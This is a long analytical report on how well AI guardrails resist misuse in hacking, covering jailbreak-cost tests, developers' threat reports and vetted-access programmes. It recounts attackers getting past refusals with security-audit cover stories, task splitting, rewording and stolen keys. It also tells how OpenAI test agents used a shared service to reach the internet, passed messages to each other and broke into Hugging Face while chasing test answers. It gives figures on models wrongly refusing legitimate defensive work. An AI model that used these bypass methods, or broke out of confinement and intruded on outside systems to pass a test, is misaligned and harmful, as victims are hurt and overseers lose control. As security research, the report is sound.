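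The test is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the platforms were. GAO did not measure uplift, meaning how much more the investigators could do with AI than with ordinary research. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms turned it into plans in hours instead of weeks or months. That may well be right, but confirming it would require a second group to plan the same attacks without AI. GAO also ran the experiment only once per platform and did not disclose which platform produced which result, so nobody can use the results to rank the platforms. Four successes in four tests don't give a success rate per attempt, because each test involved many prompts.

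Timm and colleagues say developers have worked hardest on safeguards against biological weapons and hacking. The GAO plans were instead about explosives, firearms and drones, where the guardrails may have been weaker.

### Which closed models break, and at what price

FAR.AI's test covers five subjects: hacking, chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, and explosives. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced tester. To save money, they screened each combination on a few harmful requests and tested only the promising ones on the full set of 360. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in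 at least one subject.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 by expert | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random combinations worked, close to the 2% in the calculation above. Someone who tried 100 random combinations would have had about an 84% chance of finding at least one that worked, though checking each takes several requests. The expert's choices worked 46% of the time on Gemini and 77% on Grok. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, finding a universal jailbreak that got Grok to help with hacking cost an estimated $24.

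The costs are for a search with FAR.AI's own tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The "over $14,000" entries are lower limits, because a test can miss a bypass that exists. With no successes in 1,000 random draws, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. They consider these attacks especially effective against well-defended models but too expensive for a test of this size. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's zeros therefore show only that Fable 5 and Sol resisted widely available methods. That is still a large achievement, since the same methods worked easily on two other leading models.

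The test measured whether a model gave a specific and relevant answer, but not whether a beginner could use it. Automated graders did most of the scoring. The models only wrote text in a chat, so the results don't show how easily someone could get them to attack a computer network.

AISI measures the robustness of safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its red team, which simulates attackers, has found one in every system it has tested. AISI says the answers these jailbreaks produce are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

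The time needed to bypass guardrails varies widely by system and subject. An expert took 10 minutes to bypass one leading system's guardrails against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the red team gave times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025).

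More recently, in May 2026, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star, reported that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is much closer to the figures for biology than to the 10 minutes for other subjects. OpenAI may have strengthened its hacking safeguards a great deal, but one result on a different system does not establish a trend.

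Six or seven hours is a working day for one skilled person. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, so this level of protection should stop many casual users. A well-funded group could easily pay a skilled person to do the work, though the jailbreak would have to keep working long enough to be useful.

### How open models help attackers break closed ones

An attacker who searches for a jailbreak on a hosted, closed model risks a ban. With an open-weight model, the attacker can search on their own computer and then try only the most promising results on the closed model. So the provider's monitoring, which would make 100 attempts on the closed model risky, can't detect most of them.

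An attack developed on an open model works on a closed one only if both models share the same weaknesses. They often do, because developers train on similar text and teach refusal in similar ways. The attacker can also use the open model's internal calculations to guide the search for an attack, which is impossible with a closed model that returns only answers. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used this approach to find strings of apparent nonsense that made small open models answer harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on closed chatbots, including ChatGPT.

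FAR.AI's results suggest the same, although they compare closed models with each other. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every subject, while others helped on one model or subject but not another. The expert had not tailored the combinations of techniques to any particular model.

An attacker could also use an unprotected open model to write and score jailbreak attempts. FAR.AI did something similar when it used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, to draft harmful requests and to write sample answers for the graders' checklists. It used three other open-weight models to rate the requests because closed models often refused to.

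Practising on an open model has limits, however. A downloaded model lacks the closed service's classifiers, so a jailbreak that defeats its refusal training may still trigger a filter when the attacker tries it on the closed service. Most of FAR.AI's building blocks came from public sources, and none of the combinations was universal against Fable 5 or Sol. Open weights probably help attackers most against closed models that rely heavily on refusal training.

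Open models are not always easy to jailbreak. In the *aiXamine* tests, two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored above 99 overall, higher than Claude 4.5. But Davies described open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Both can be true, because someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals directly, without a jailbreak.

### Can developers patch the holes?

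Defenders of closed models reply that developers can repair them. After describing FAR.AI's results, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a closed lab can patch a jailbroken model, but nobody can recall open weights. The size of this advantage depends on how quickly patches arrive and how long they keep working.

Attackers can bypass safeguards faster than developers can repair them. In December 2025, GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* mentioned researchers who said they had bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release. Anthropic took longer to repair Fable 5, and had the new classifier ready within 18 days of the export controls. It had suspended the model in the meantime, but most jailbreaks do not lead a company to withdraw its product, so customers can keep using the flawed version while the developer works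 on a fix.

Developers act on testers' reports. AISI says that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and led to mitigations. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that its disclosures led to fixes at OpenAI and Google. Neither account gives the time from report to repair, which would be the most useful figure.

A patch that blocks only one wording of a jailbreak leaves the underlying weakness in place. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote a new version of each using the same idea. Many of the new versions worked on Grok and Gemini.

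A developer can fix jailbreaks in one subject without fixing them in others. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5, so SpaceXAI had apparently fixed something. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have held up better. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, or in their successors. It attributes the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, and argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. If so, Google and SpaceXAI could fix most of these weaknesses by copying their competitors. Doing so may not stop unpublished attacks, and FAR.AI has said that many of the problems it finds still have no technical solution.

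A fix can also make the product worse for honest users, as the new classifier did for programmers using Fable 5. A developer under pressure from customers may later loosen the filter, and will then have to check that the old jailbreak still fails.

A developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about. Testers report the ones they find, but a criminal has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret and use it sparingly, because heavy use draws the company's attention to an account.

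## What have guardrails achieved against real attackers?

GAO, AISI and FAR.AI all measured guardrails with testers who were trying to break them. Criminals and spies want something else, such as a company's customer records, and a guardrail matters to them only if it stops or slows them. The main public evidence of how often that happens is in the threat reports that AI developers publish about accounts they have banned. These reports contain more information about what got through than about what guardrails prevented, because an attacker who gives up after the first refusal leaves little to investigate.

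### The 832 banned accounts

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study leaves out other accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking in the same period because they lacked enough detail to classify. The team summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do, which produced 13,873 observations.

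Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. The most common purpose was developing capabilities, which 574 accounts (69%) did, including malware in 560 of them. About 65% used Claude to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one machine to another inside a breached network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

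The low figure for lateral movement does not show that guardrails blocked it. Attackers may have used ordinary hacking tools for that stage or never gotten into a network. Malware is among the clearest cases of prohibited use, yet hundreds of accounts had used Claude for it before Anthropic banned them. Guru and colleagues don't report how many such requests Claude refused, so their figures don't show how often attackers or guardrails succeeded. By the time they published in June 2026, Anthropic had added real-time blocks on ransomware and mass data theft to its most capable models, so many of the 832 accounts probably faced weaker guardrails than a new customer would today.

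The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A hypothetical example shows how much detection would have to improve to explain the whole rise. Suppose each half-year had 1,000 low-risk accounts and 500 riskier ones, and Anthropic at first caught and documented a fifth of each. Riskier accounts would make up 100 of the 300 in its sample, or 33%. If Anthropic then caught half of the riskier accounts but still a fifth of the low-risk ones, the riskier share would rise to 250 of 450, or 56%, without any change in the attackers.

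Detection of risky accounts would therefore have to improve about two and a half times as much as detection of the rest. That would be a large difference for six months, but it isn't impossible, since Anthropic improved its hacking classifiers during the second half of the study. Guru and colleagues also found a change in what people asked for. Observations of account discovery, which usually means listing the users of a system the attacker has already entered, rose by 8.9%, while capability development fell by 12%. Some of the rise in risk is probably real, but the study can't show how much.

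### Three campaigns

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for a group it considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group ran the spying campaign behind the most dangerous account in the study. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains how the group got past Claude's refusal training. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies carrying out defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

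Refusal training forced the group's operators to use a cover story, but the story worked. Monitoring detected their sustained activity in mid-September 2025. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaign had been running by then. Over the next ten days the company investigated, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. There is no sign that guardrails protected the targets that escaped. Claude's mistakes may have helped some of them, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

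Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group set up AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite the malware until it went undetected. It stole mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

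Anthropic describes no refusal or block that slowed GTG-20006 down, and gives no duration. Fable 5's classifiers should always block attempts to hide malware from security software, but the group was using Claude models with lighter guardrails, which failed to stop this kind of work.

The third case involves criminals whom Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. During several break-ins they found API keys, strings of characters that let a program use an AI service on the key owner's account. They used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, continued an attack on a nonprofit and worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic again mentions no refusals. It eventually banned the accounts it had linked to the group and worked with victims, companies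 and authorities to repair the damage.

Comparing how long the attacks took with how long the attackers kept their access shows why a ban often comes too late:

| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliate goes from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems | about 3 hours |
| ShinyHunters affiliate copies login tokens for more than 40 organisations | about 34 hours |
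| Anthropic investigates GTG-1002 and bans its accounts | 10 days |
| ShinyHunters affiliates use one stolen AI key | about 3 weeks |
| A hacktivist, GTG-50029, runs a campaign on stolen AI keys | a month |

A ban after three weeks does not help a company that lost its data on the first day, but it may protect the next victims, and it forces the attackers to find another account or model. The investigation can help more than the ban, because a company that learns of an intrusion can change its passwords and remove the intruder. Banning GTG-1002 from Claude did not by itself remove the group from any network, and there was evidence that the group had already passed its access to other teams.

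Anthropic also records refusals in its cases of political manipulation. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to claims from anonymous sources. The seller of an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia reworded refused requests in milder terms. Both operations continued, though the first refusal may have mattered a great deal to the people Claude declined to name.

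### Stolen keys and disposable accounts

An attacker with a stolen key doesn't need their own account. The key's owner pays the bill, and the attack appears under the owner's name. The hacktivist GTG-50029 collected several such keys and switched between them, so that the malicious requests blended in with each owner's normal traffic. This makes it harder to find attackers by counting flags per account, because most of the activity is legitimate. The campaign had 42 targets and reached the internal systems of at least 14 of them.

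Other attackers create accounts in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a China-linked group that tried to automate registering premium AI accounts, passing the phone check and immediately cancelling the subscription. Another group pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Anthropic reports that one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while mass-producing fake news. Anthropic banned the operation and then built detectors for its behaviour, because it expected the person to return under new names.

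Google also examined Android malware called PROMPTSPY, which sent descriptions of the victim's screen to Gemini and received instructions on where to tap. Its makers could remotely send new Gemini keys to infected phones if Google disabled the old ones. Google says it disabled the assets connected with this activity.

Many attackers buy access to guarded models. In January 2026, Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* described a marketplace that sold hijacked AI access at 40 to 60% below the normal price. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found discounts of 70 to 90% in some cases. At those prices, criminals pay less for guarded models than honest customers do, despite bans and identity checks.

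However, Google found that marketplace prices for stolen access more than doubled during 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. This could mean that bans and better security have made accounts scarcer, or that more criminals want them. Google does report growing demand, but without figures for how many accounts are on sale, we can't tell from the price alone which explanation is right.

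### Nothing found on Fable and Mythos

In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking activity on Fable or Mythos. All the hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says Fable and Mythos have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful hacking tasks.

This is the result to expect if those safeguards work, because an attacker whose requests Fable 5 kept passing to the older model might settle for that model or leave. But other causes could have produced the same result.

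Attackers may not have had access. This is a good explanation for Mythos, which Anthropic gives only to approved organisations, and one case supports it directly. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, stole production keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. This is better evidence for access controls than for classifiers, which the attacker never got far enough to test.

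Lack of access is a weaker explanation for Fable, which anyone can use, and timing matters more. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was suspended for part of that month, so the public could use it for only about two of the nine months the report covers. Some of the campaigns had begun before it existed. Investigations also take time, so misuse from July or August might not have come to light by September.

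Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. It did find one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without authorisation) involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, so its monitoring can catch at least some rule-breaking on these models. An attacker who asks only harmless-looking questions is harder to catch.

It would help a lot to know how many requests Fable's filters blocked from people whom Anthropic later banned for hacking. A large number would suggest that attackers tried Fable and failed, while a number near zero would suggest that they stayed away or went unnoticed. Without that figure, the absence of known cases is modest evidence that the stronger guardrails work, and it would be much better evidence if it lasted another year.

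### What OpenAI and Google have found

OpenAI has reported a clear case of attackers working around a refusal. Its *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banning accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups and were developing malware. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* adds that the operators asked for step-by-step coding help after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests. The refusal slowed them down, though probably less than it would have slowed beginners.

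The 2026 reports suggest that even a successful ban may remove only a small part of an operation. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted a supposed Israel-based institute of experts. The investigation started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website full of copied and misattributed academic work. The campaign seems to have reached few people, but OpenAI does not attribute this to its guardrails.

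In October, OpenAI banned accounts connected to a Russian campaign in Latin America that had set up a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, had produced much of the centre's published material. Losing ChatGPT would not have stopped them from writing. Because the operation depended on secrecy, OpenAI could damage it more by publishing its findings than by banning its accounts.

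Google has seen attackers use the same kind of cover story that worked for GTG-1002. A group called UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert and described its search for router flaws as an audit. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this a simple technique. It responds by disabling accounts and using what it learns to improve its classifiers and models. It doesn't report how often the technique succeeded, but attackers were still using this kind of cover story in spring 2026, half a year after Anthropic publicised it, which suggests they expected it to work.

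### Why attackers use guarded models when free ones exist

Criminals could run an open-weight model unobserved, yet they use services that keep records, can close accounts and may pass evidence to the police. The cases suggest several explanations for this, some better supported than others.

One obvious reason attackers seek out guarded models is that they are more capable. The best evidence is GTG-50020, which tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased model and would have had little reason to if a free download worked as well. Underground sellers also use the names of leading models to attract customers. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap Claude access, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. The fraud worked because people wanted Claude in particular. Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit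 Gemini AI...* describes the reverse deception, in which a criminal service named Xanthorox claimed to be a private, custom-built AI but actually ran on a combination of commercial and open-source products.

For much of what attackers do, the convenience of a product probably matters more than the capability of its model. Writing scripts and disguising code are the most common uses in the study of 832 accounts, and weaker models can do a fair amount of both. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, a finished product that can run commands and edit files. GTG-1002 connected the same product to standard hacking tools and had a working attack system without training or hosting a model. In *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year*, published by the security company eSentire, the company's Alexander Feick says part of the demand for stolen accounts comes from the many hacker crews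 that just want AI tools.

A guarded model can be cheaper for a thief than an open-weight one. A large open-weight model is free to download but not to run, especially in an attack with many agents, while someone with a stolen key to a guarded model pays for neither the model nor the computing. Okta describes one organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it discovered the fraud. The price advantage isn't permanent, because thieves can steal computing too. In an intrusion that Google investigated, the attacker used a leaked credential to set up AI services and powerful computers inside the victim's cloud account. An attacker could run an open-weight model on such machines just as easily.

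Stolen accounts also reduce the risk of getting caught, which is the main disadvantage of a guarded service for attackers. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* argues that attackers look for stolen, free or unguarded access because commercial providers detect abuse and payments leave a trail. This is indirect evidence that monitoring has some effect, since criminals could otherwise sign up with their own credit cards.

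Attackers may also have stayed with guarded models because the guardrails on most of them did not get in the way enough to make them leave. GTG-20006 and the ShinyHunters affiliates ran long campaigns with Claude, and Anthropic does not report any sign that refusals made them consider an alternative. If weak guardrails are the reason they stayed, stronger ones would push some of these groups towards other models. The effect on harm would depend on how much less capable those models are.

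### What a developer cannot see

All of these reports have a selection problem because a developer sees only the misuse of its own service. Anthropic acknowledged in its account of GTG-1002 that "we only have visibility into Claude usage". An attacker who switches to a downloaded model no longer appears in the company's records, and the company may count that as a success even if the attacks continue.

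Published case studies can make guardrails look less effective than they are, because people who give up after a refusal rarely appear in them. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable or new. The published cases therefore overrepresent persistent and skilled attackers. They can show that a guardrail failed against a particular group, but not what share of all attackers it stopped.

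A discovery by Google shows how attackers can use AI outside a developer's view. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker, that it believed criminals had developed with AI. It based this on the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. Google did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, in which case monitoring Gemini could not have caught them. Google found the exploit before the criminals could carry out a planned mass attack, and worked with the software's maker to disrupt it.

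The other discovery was a server that an attacker had left exposed. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), the system on it compared popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it without human involvement. The operator had connected the system to several leading commercial models and to models running locally. Each commercial provider could have seen only its own part of the work, and none could have seen the local part. If one provider had closed the account, the operator might have been able to give its part of the work to another model.

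OpenAI likewise observes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

Better evidence would have to come from investigations of real attacks. Investigators who recover an attacker's server or tools can sometimes identify every model involved, with or without guardrails, as Google did with the exposed server. If they routinely recorded this, researchers could see whether attackers switch to local models after a developer tightens its guardrails, and whether their attacks are less successful after they switch.

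## What do guardrails cost defenders, and does vetted access help?

An attacker who meets a refusal can invent a cover story, buy a stolen account or switch to another model. A company's security staff have fewer options because they have to follow their employer's rules and the AI provider's terms. If a model refuses in the middle of an attack, they lose time while the intruder keeps working. Because many hacking requests are dual-use, a developer who makes a guardrail stricter usually turns away more defenders along with the attackers.

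Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that developers should make this trade-off explicit. Their framework scores a request on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often honest users make such requests. Checking a private program for common flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing an exploit for each flaw contributes much more, and finding vulnerable machines and running the exploits on them carries out nearly all of it.

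The framework deliberately ignores the reason a user gives. In one example, the team wrote two requests for the same actions with different introductions, and three leading models all refused one and carried out the other. Developers still have to decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's security team ran into this problem in July 2026, while responding to the break-in by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

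OpenAI used ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. Most of the tasks require a working exploit. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers that check customers' requests, so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The models ran as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service.

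Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), stuck agents found flaws in the shared service and used it to reach the internet and leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work separately. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into part of its production systems, using login credentials left exposed online and previously unknown flaws. They ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

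The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Most already had the answer that OpenAI's grader would accept, but they had read online about a stricter version of the test and kept going to satisfy a check that OpenAI wasn't running.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The team then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the intruder had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first sent the log to leading hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

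Hugging Face used Z.ai's published version of GLM-5.2 and mentions no changes to it. If it made none, the defenders didn't need an unprotected version, because the model's refusal training didn't block the forensic work. Running the model themselves avoided the hosted services' filters and kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

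Neither company knew at first that OpenAI's models were responsible. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Three days later, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

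### Testing without safeguards

A laboratory can turn off refusals for a test and keep monitoring on, but OpenAI's monitors of the agents' written reasoning did not run during these tests. The agents also worked without the instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial models to stay within bounds, and without the "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions.

OpenAI later tested what these protections would have done. In preliminary experiments, the standard commercial instructions and software reduced the tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of up to 100 or more. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also says the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI produced these results itself, after it knew what to look for.

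An alert might not have been enough, either. On June 27 a security tool detected earlier activity by agents in the same test. Staff traced it to the agents' message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After an alert of the most serious kind, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

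The problem has also occurred outside OpenAI's own laboratory. OpenAI has disclosed separate incidents at two external testing organisations, where its models reached the public internet during hacking tests with reduced safeguards.

### How often models refuse defenders

Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost to refusals, and a single incident can't show how common they are. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured them using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests were for legitimate defence, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2% overall, but the rate depended heavily on the task:

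| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways to attack a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 only 6.6%. These figures include some requests that got partial help, because the researchers counted vague, generic answers as refusals. The models are also old, as all three came out in 2024.

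Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But these rates imply that only about one request in 20 contained such a word, so roughly 250 of the 291 refused requests did not. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals much better from a request's overall meaning than from its vocabulary. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that resemble attacks, including many defensive ones.

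A more recent test suggests that strict filters can make a model nearly unusable for some security work. In *Choose your fighter*, Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, gave AI models 80,054 simulated log records and asked them to judge whether the records were real. Fable's safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts, and Talos dropped Fable from the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task at every setting, though Talos allowed some retries.

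Log analysis was the one task in the table that produced no refusals, but the students asked single questions. Talos had each model search through the files by itself and write a report. A long investigation like that gives a filter many more opportunities to stop the work, which may explain the Fable result. Talos also ran only 31 attempts with Fable, all on one dataset, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Fable refuses defenders in general.

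### Who bears the cost

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that refusals mainly hinder defenders. Most security teams can't afford to build and run a leading model, so they rent one and accept the provider's rules. An attacker can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses. Talos considers this disadvantage for defenders reasonable while hosted models are far ahead, but says open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning.

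Talos is right that defenders are less free to avoid guardrails, but it goes too far in saying that attackers face no penalty. Many attackers still use guarded services, where they have to disguise requests, replace banned accounts and risk exposure. Defenders also benefit when guardrails prevent attacks, and Talos doesn't estimate how many they prevent. Without that estimate, Talos can show that guardrails burden defenders more than attackers, but not that they leave defenders worse off overall.

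The problem could get worse as companies automate their defences. A person can reword a refused question or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent might fail silently, leaving a system exposed while reporting the job as done. In Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that*, a researcher worries that an intruder could derail an automated investigation by accident or on purpose. The researcher accepts guardrails but wants each security team to control its own and to be able to lift particular ones for authorised work.

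Talos suggests several ways to get that control, each with drawbacks. A company can run a model on its own hardware, but buying the chips may take months and running them takes specialists. It can rent computing power to run a model of its choice, though capacity without the provider's filters is often scarce. It can keep using a hosted model and automatically send refused requests to a smaller one it controls, but then it has two systems to maintain. Companies in the same industry could also share a model, if they can agree on rules and if there is enough capacity when they all need it at once.

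### Why a claim of permission is not enough

A simpler solution, in which defenders tell the model that they have permission, seemed to backfire in the student competition. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate for the whole group fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may have come from trying again, since a model can respond differently to the same request. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks.

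Newer models may instead accept users' claims too readily. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security researchers who examined his files found that he had presented the attacks as authorised tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past those by rewording his requests.

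Campbell and colleagues want models to reason better about intent and authorisation. Linder and colleagues think a request alone can't reliably reveal intent, and the hacker's success supports that view. A developer who wants to treat defenders and attackers differently needs evidence from outside the conversation.

### Anthropic's programmes

Vetted access provides that evidence by checking customers before they send their requests. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works as follows:

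1. **Application.** The customer signs in to a verification portal, links the account through which it uses Claude and describes the work that the filters are blocking. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* also has a route for customers who use Claude through another company's coding tool, if that company supports the programme. Applying is free.
2. **Approval.** Anthropic decides whether the work has a legitimate defensive purpose. A notice to one successful applicant, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), says the approval covers a single organisation account. A company with several has to apply for each.
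3. **Looser filters.** Anthropic relaxes its blocks on dual-use work, but only for the uses the customer described. It still blocks prohibited activities, including the building of systems for controlling hacked computers remotely.
4. **Monitoring.** Anthropic keeps watching how the customer uses the model. It can narrow or withdraw the approval if the work goes beyond what it agreed to.

Monitoring requires stored data, but some customers have arranged for Anthropic not to keep theirs. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form said that these customers weren't eligible. By July they could set up a separate workspace with data retention turned on, and Anthropic has since made exceptions for some customers. The condition can also affect people who use Claude through other products. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* warns users of its programming tool that it can't honour their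 privacy settings for requests to a Claude model with the hacking safeguards turned off.

It isn't clear how much approval reduces refusals. Fable blocked two thirds of Talos's attempts, even though Talos was using an account in the programme. In July, Anthropic described the programme as covering its Opus and Sonnet models, so the looser filters may not have applied to Fable. Even if they didn't, the result shows that a vetted defender could have trouble using Anthropic's strongest public model.

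The Cyber Verification Program loosens filters on models that are already public, but Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models more tightly. It released the first, Mythos Preview, under Project Glasswing, which controls who can use the model at all. Guru and colleagues say one purpose of Glasswing is to study what the company's most capable model could do in an attack before the public gets access, so that Anthropic can design safeguards in time.

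### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber to Boost Defensive Cybersecurity Capabilities*. In April it announced plans to expand the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of verified security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

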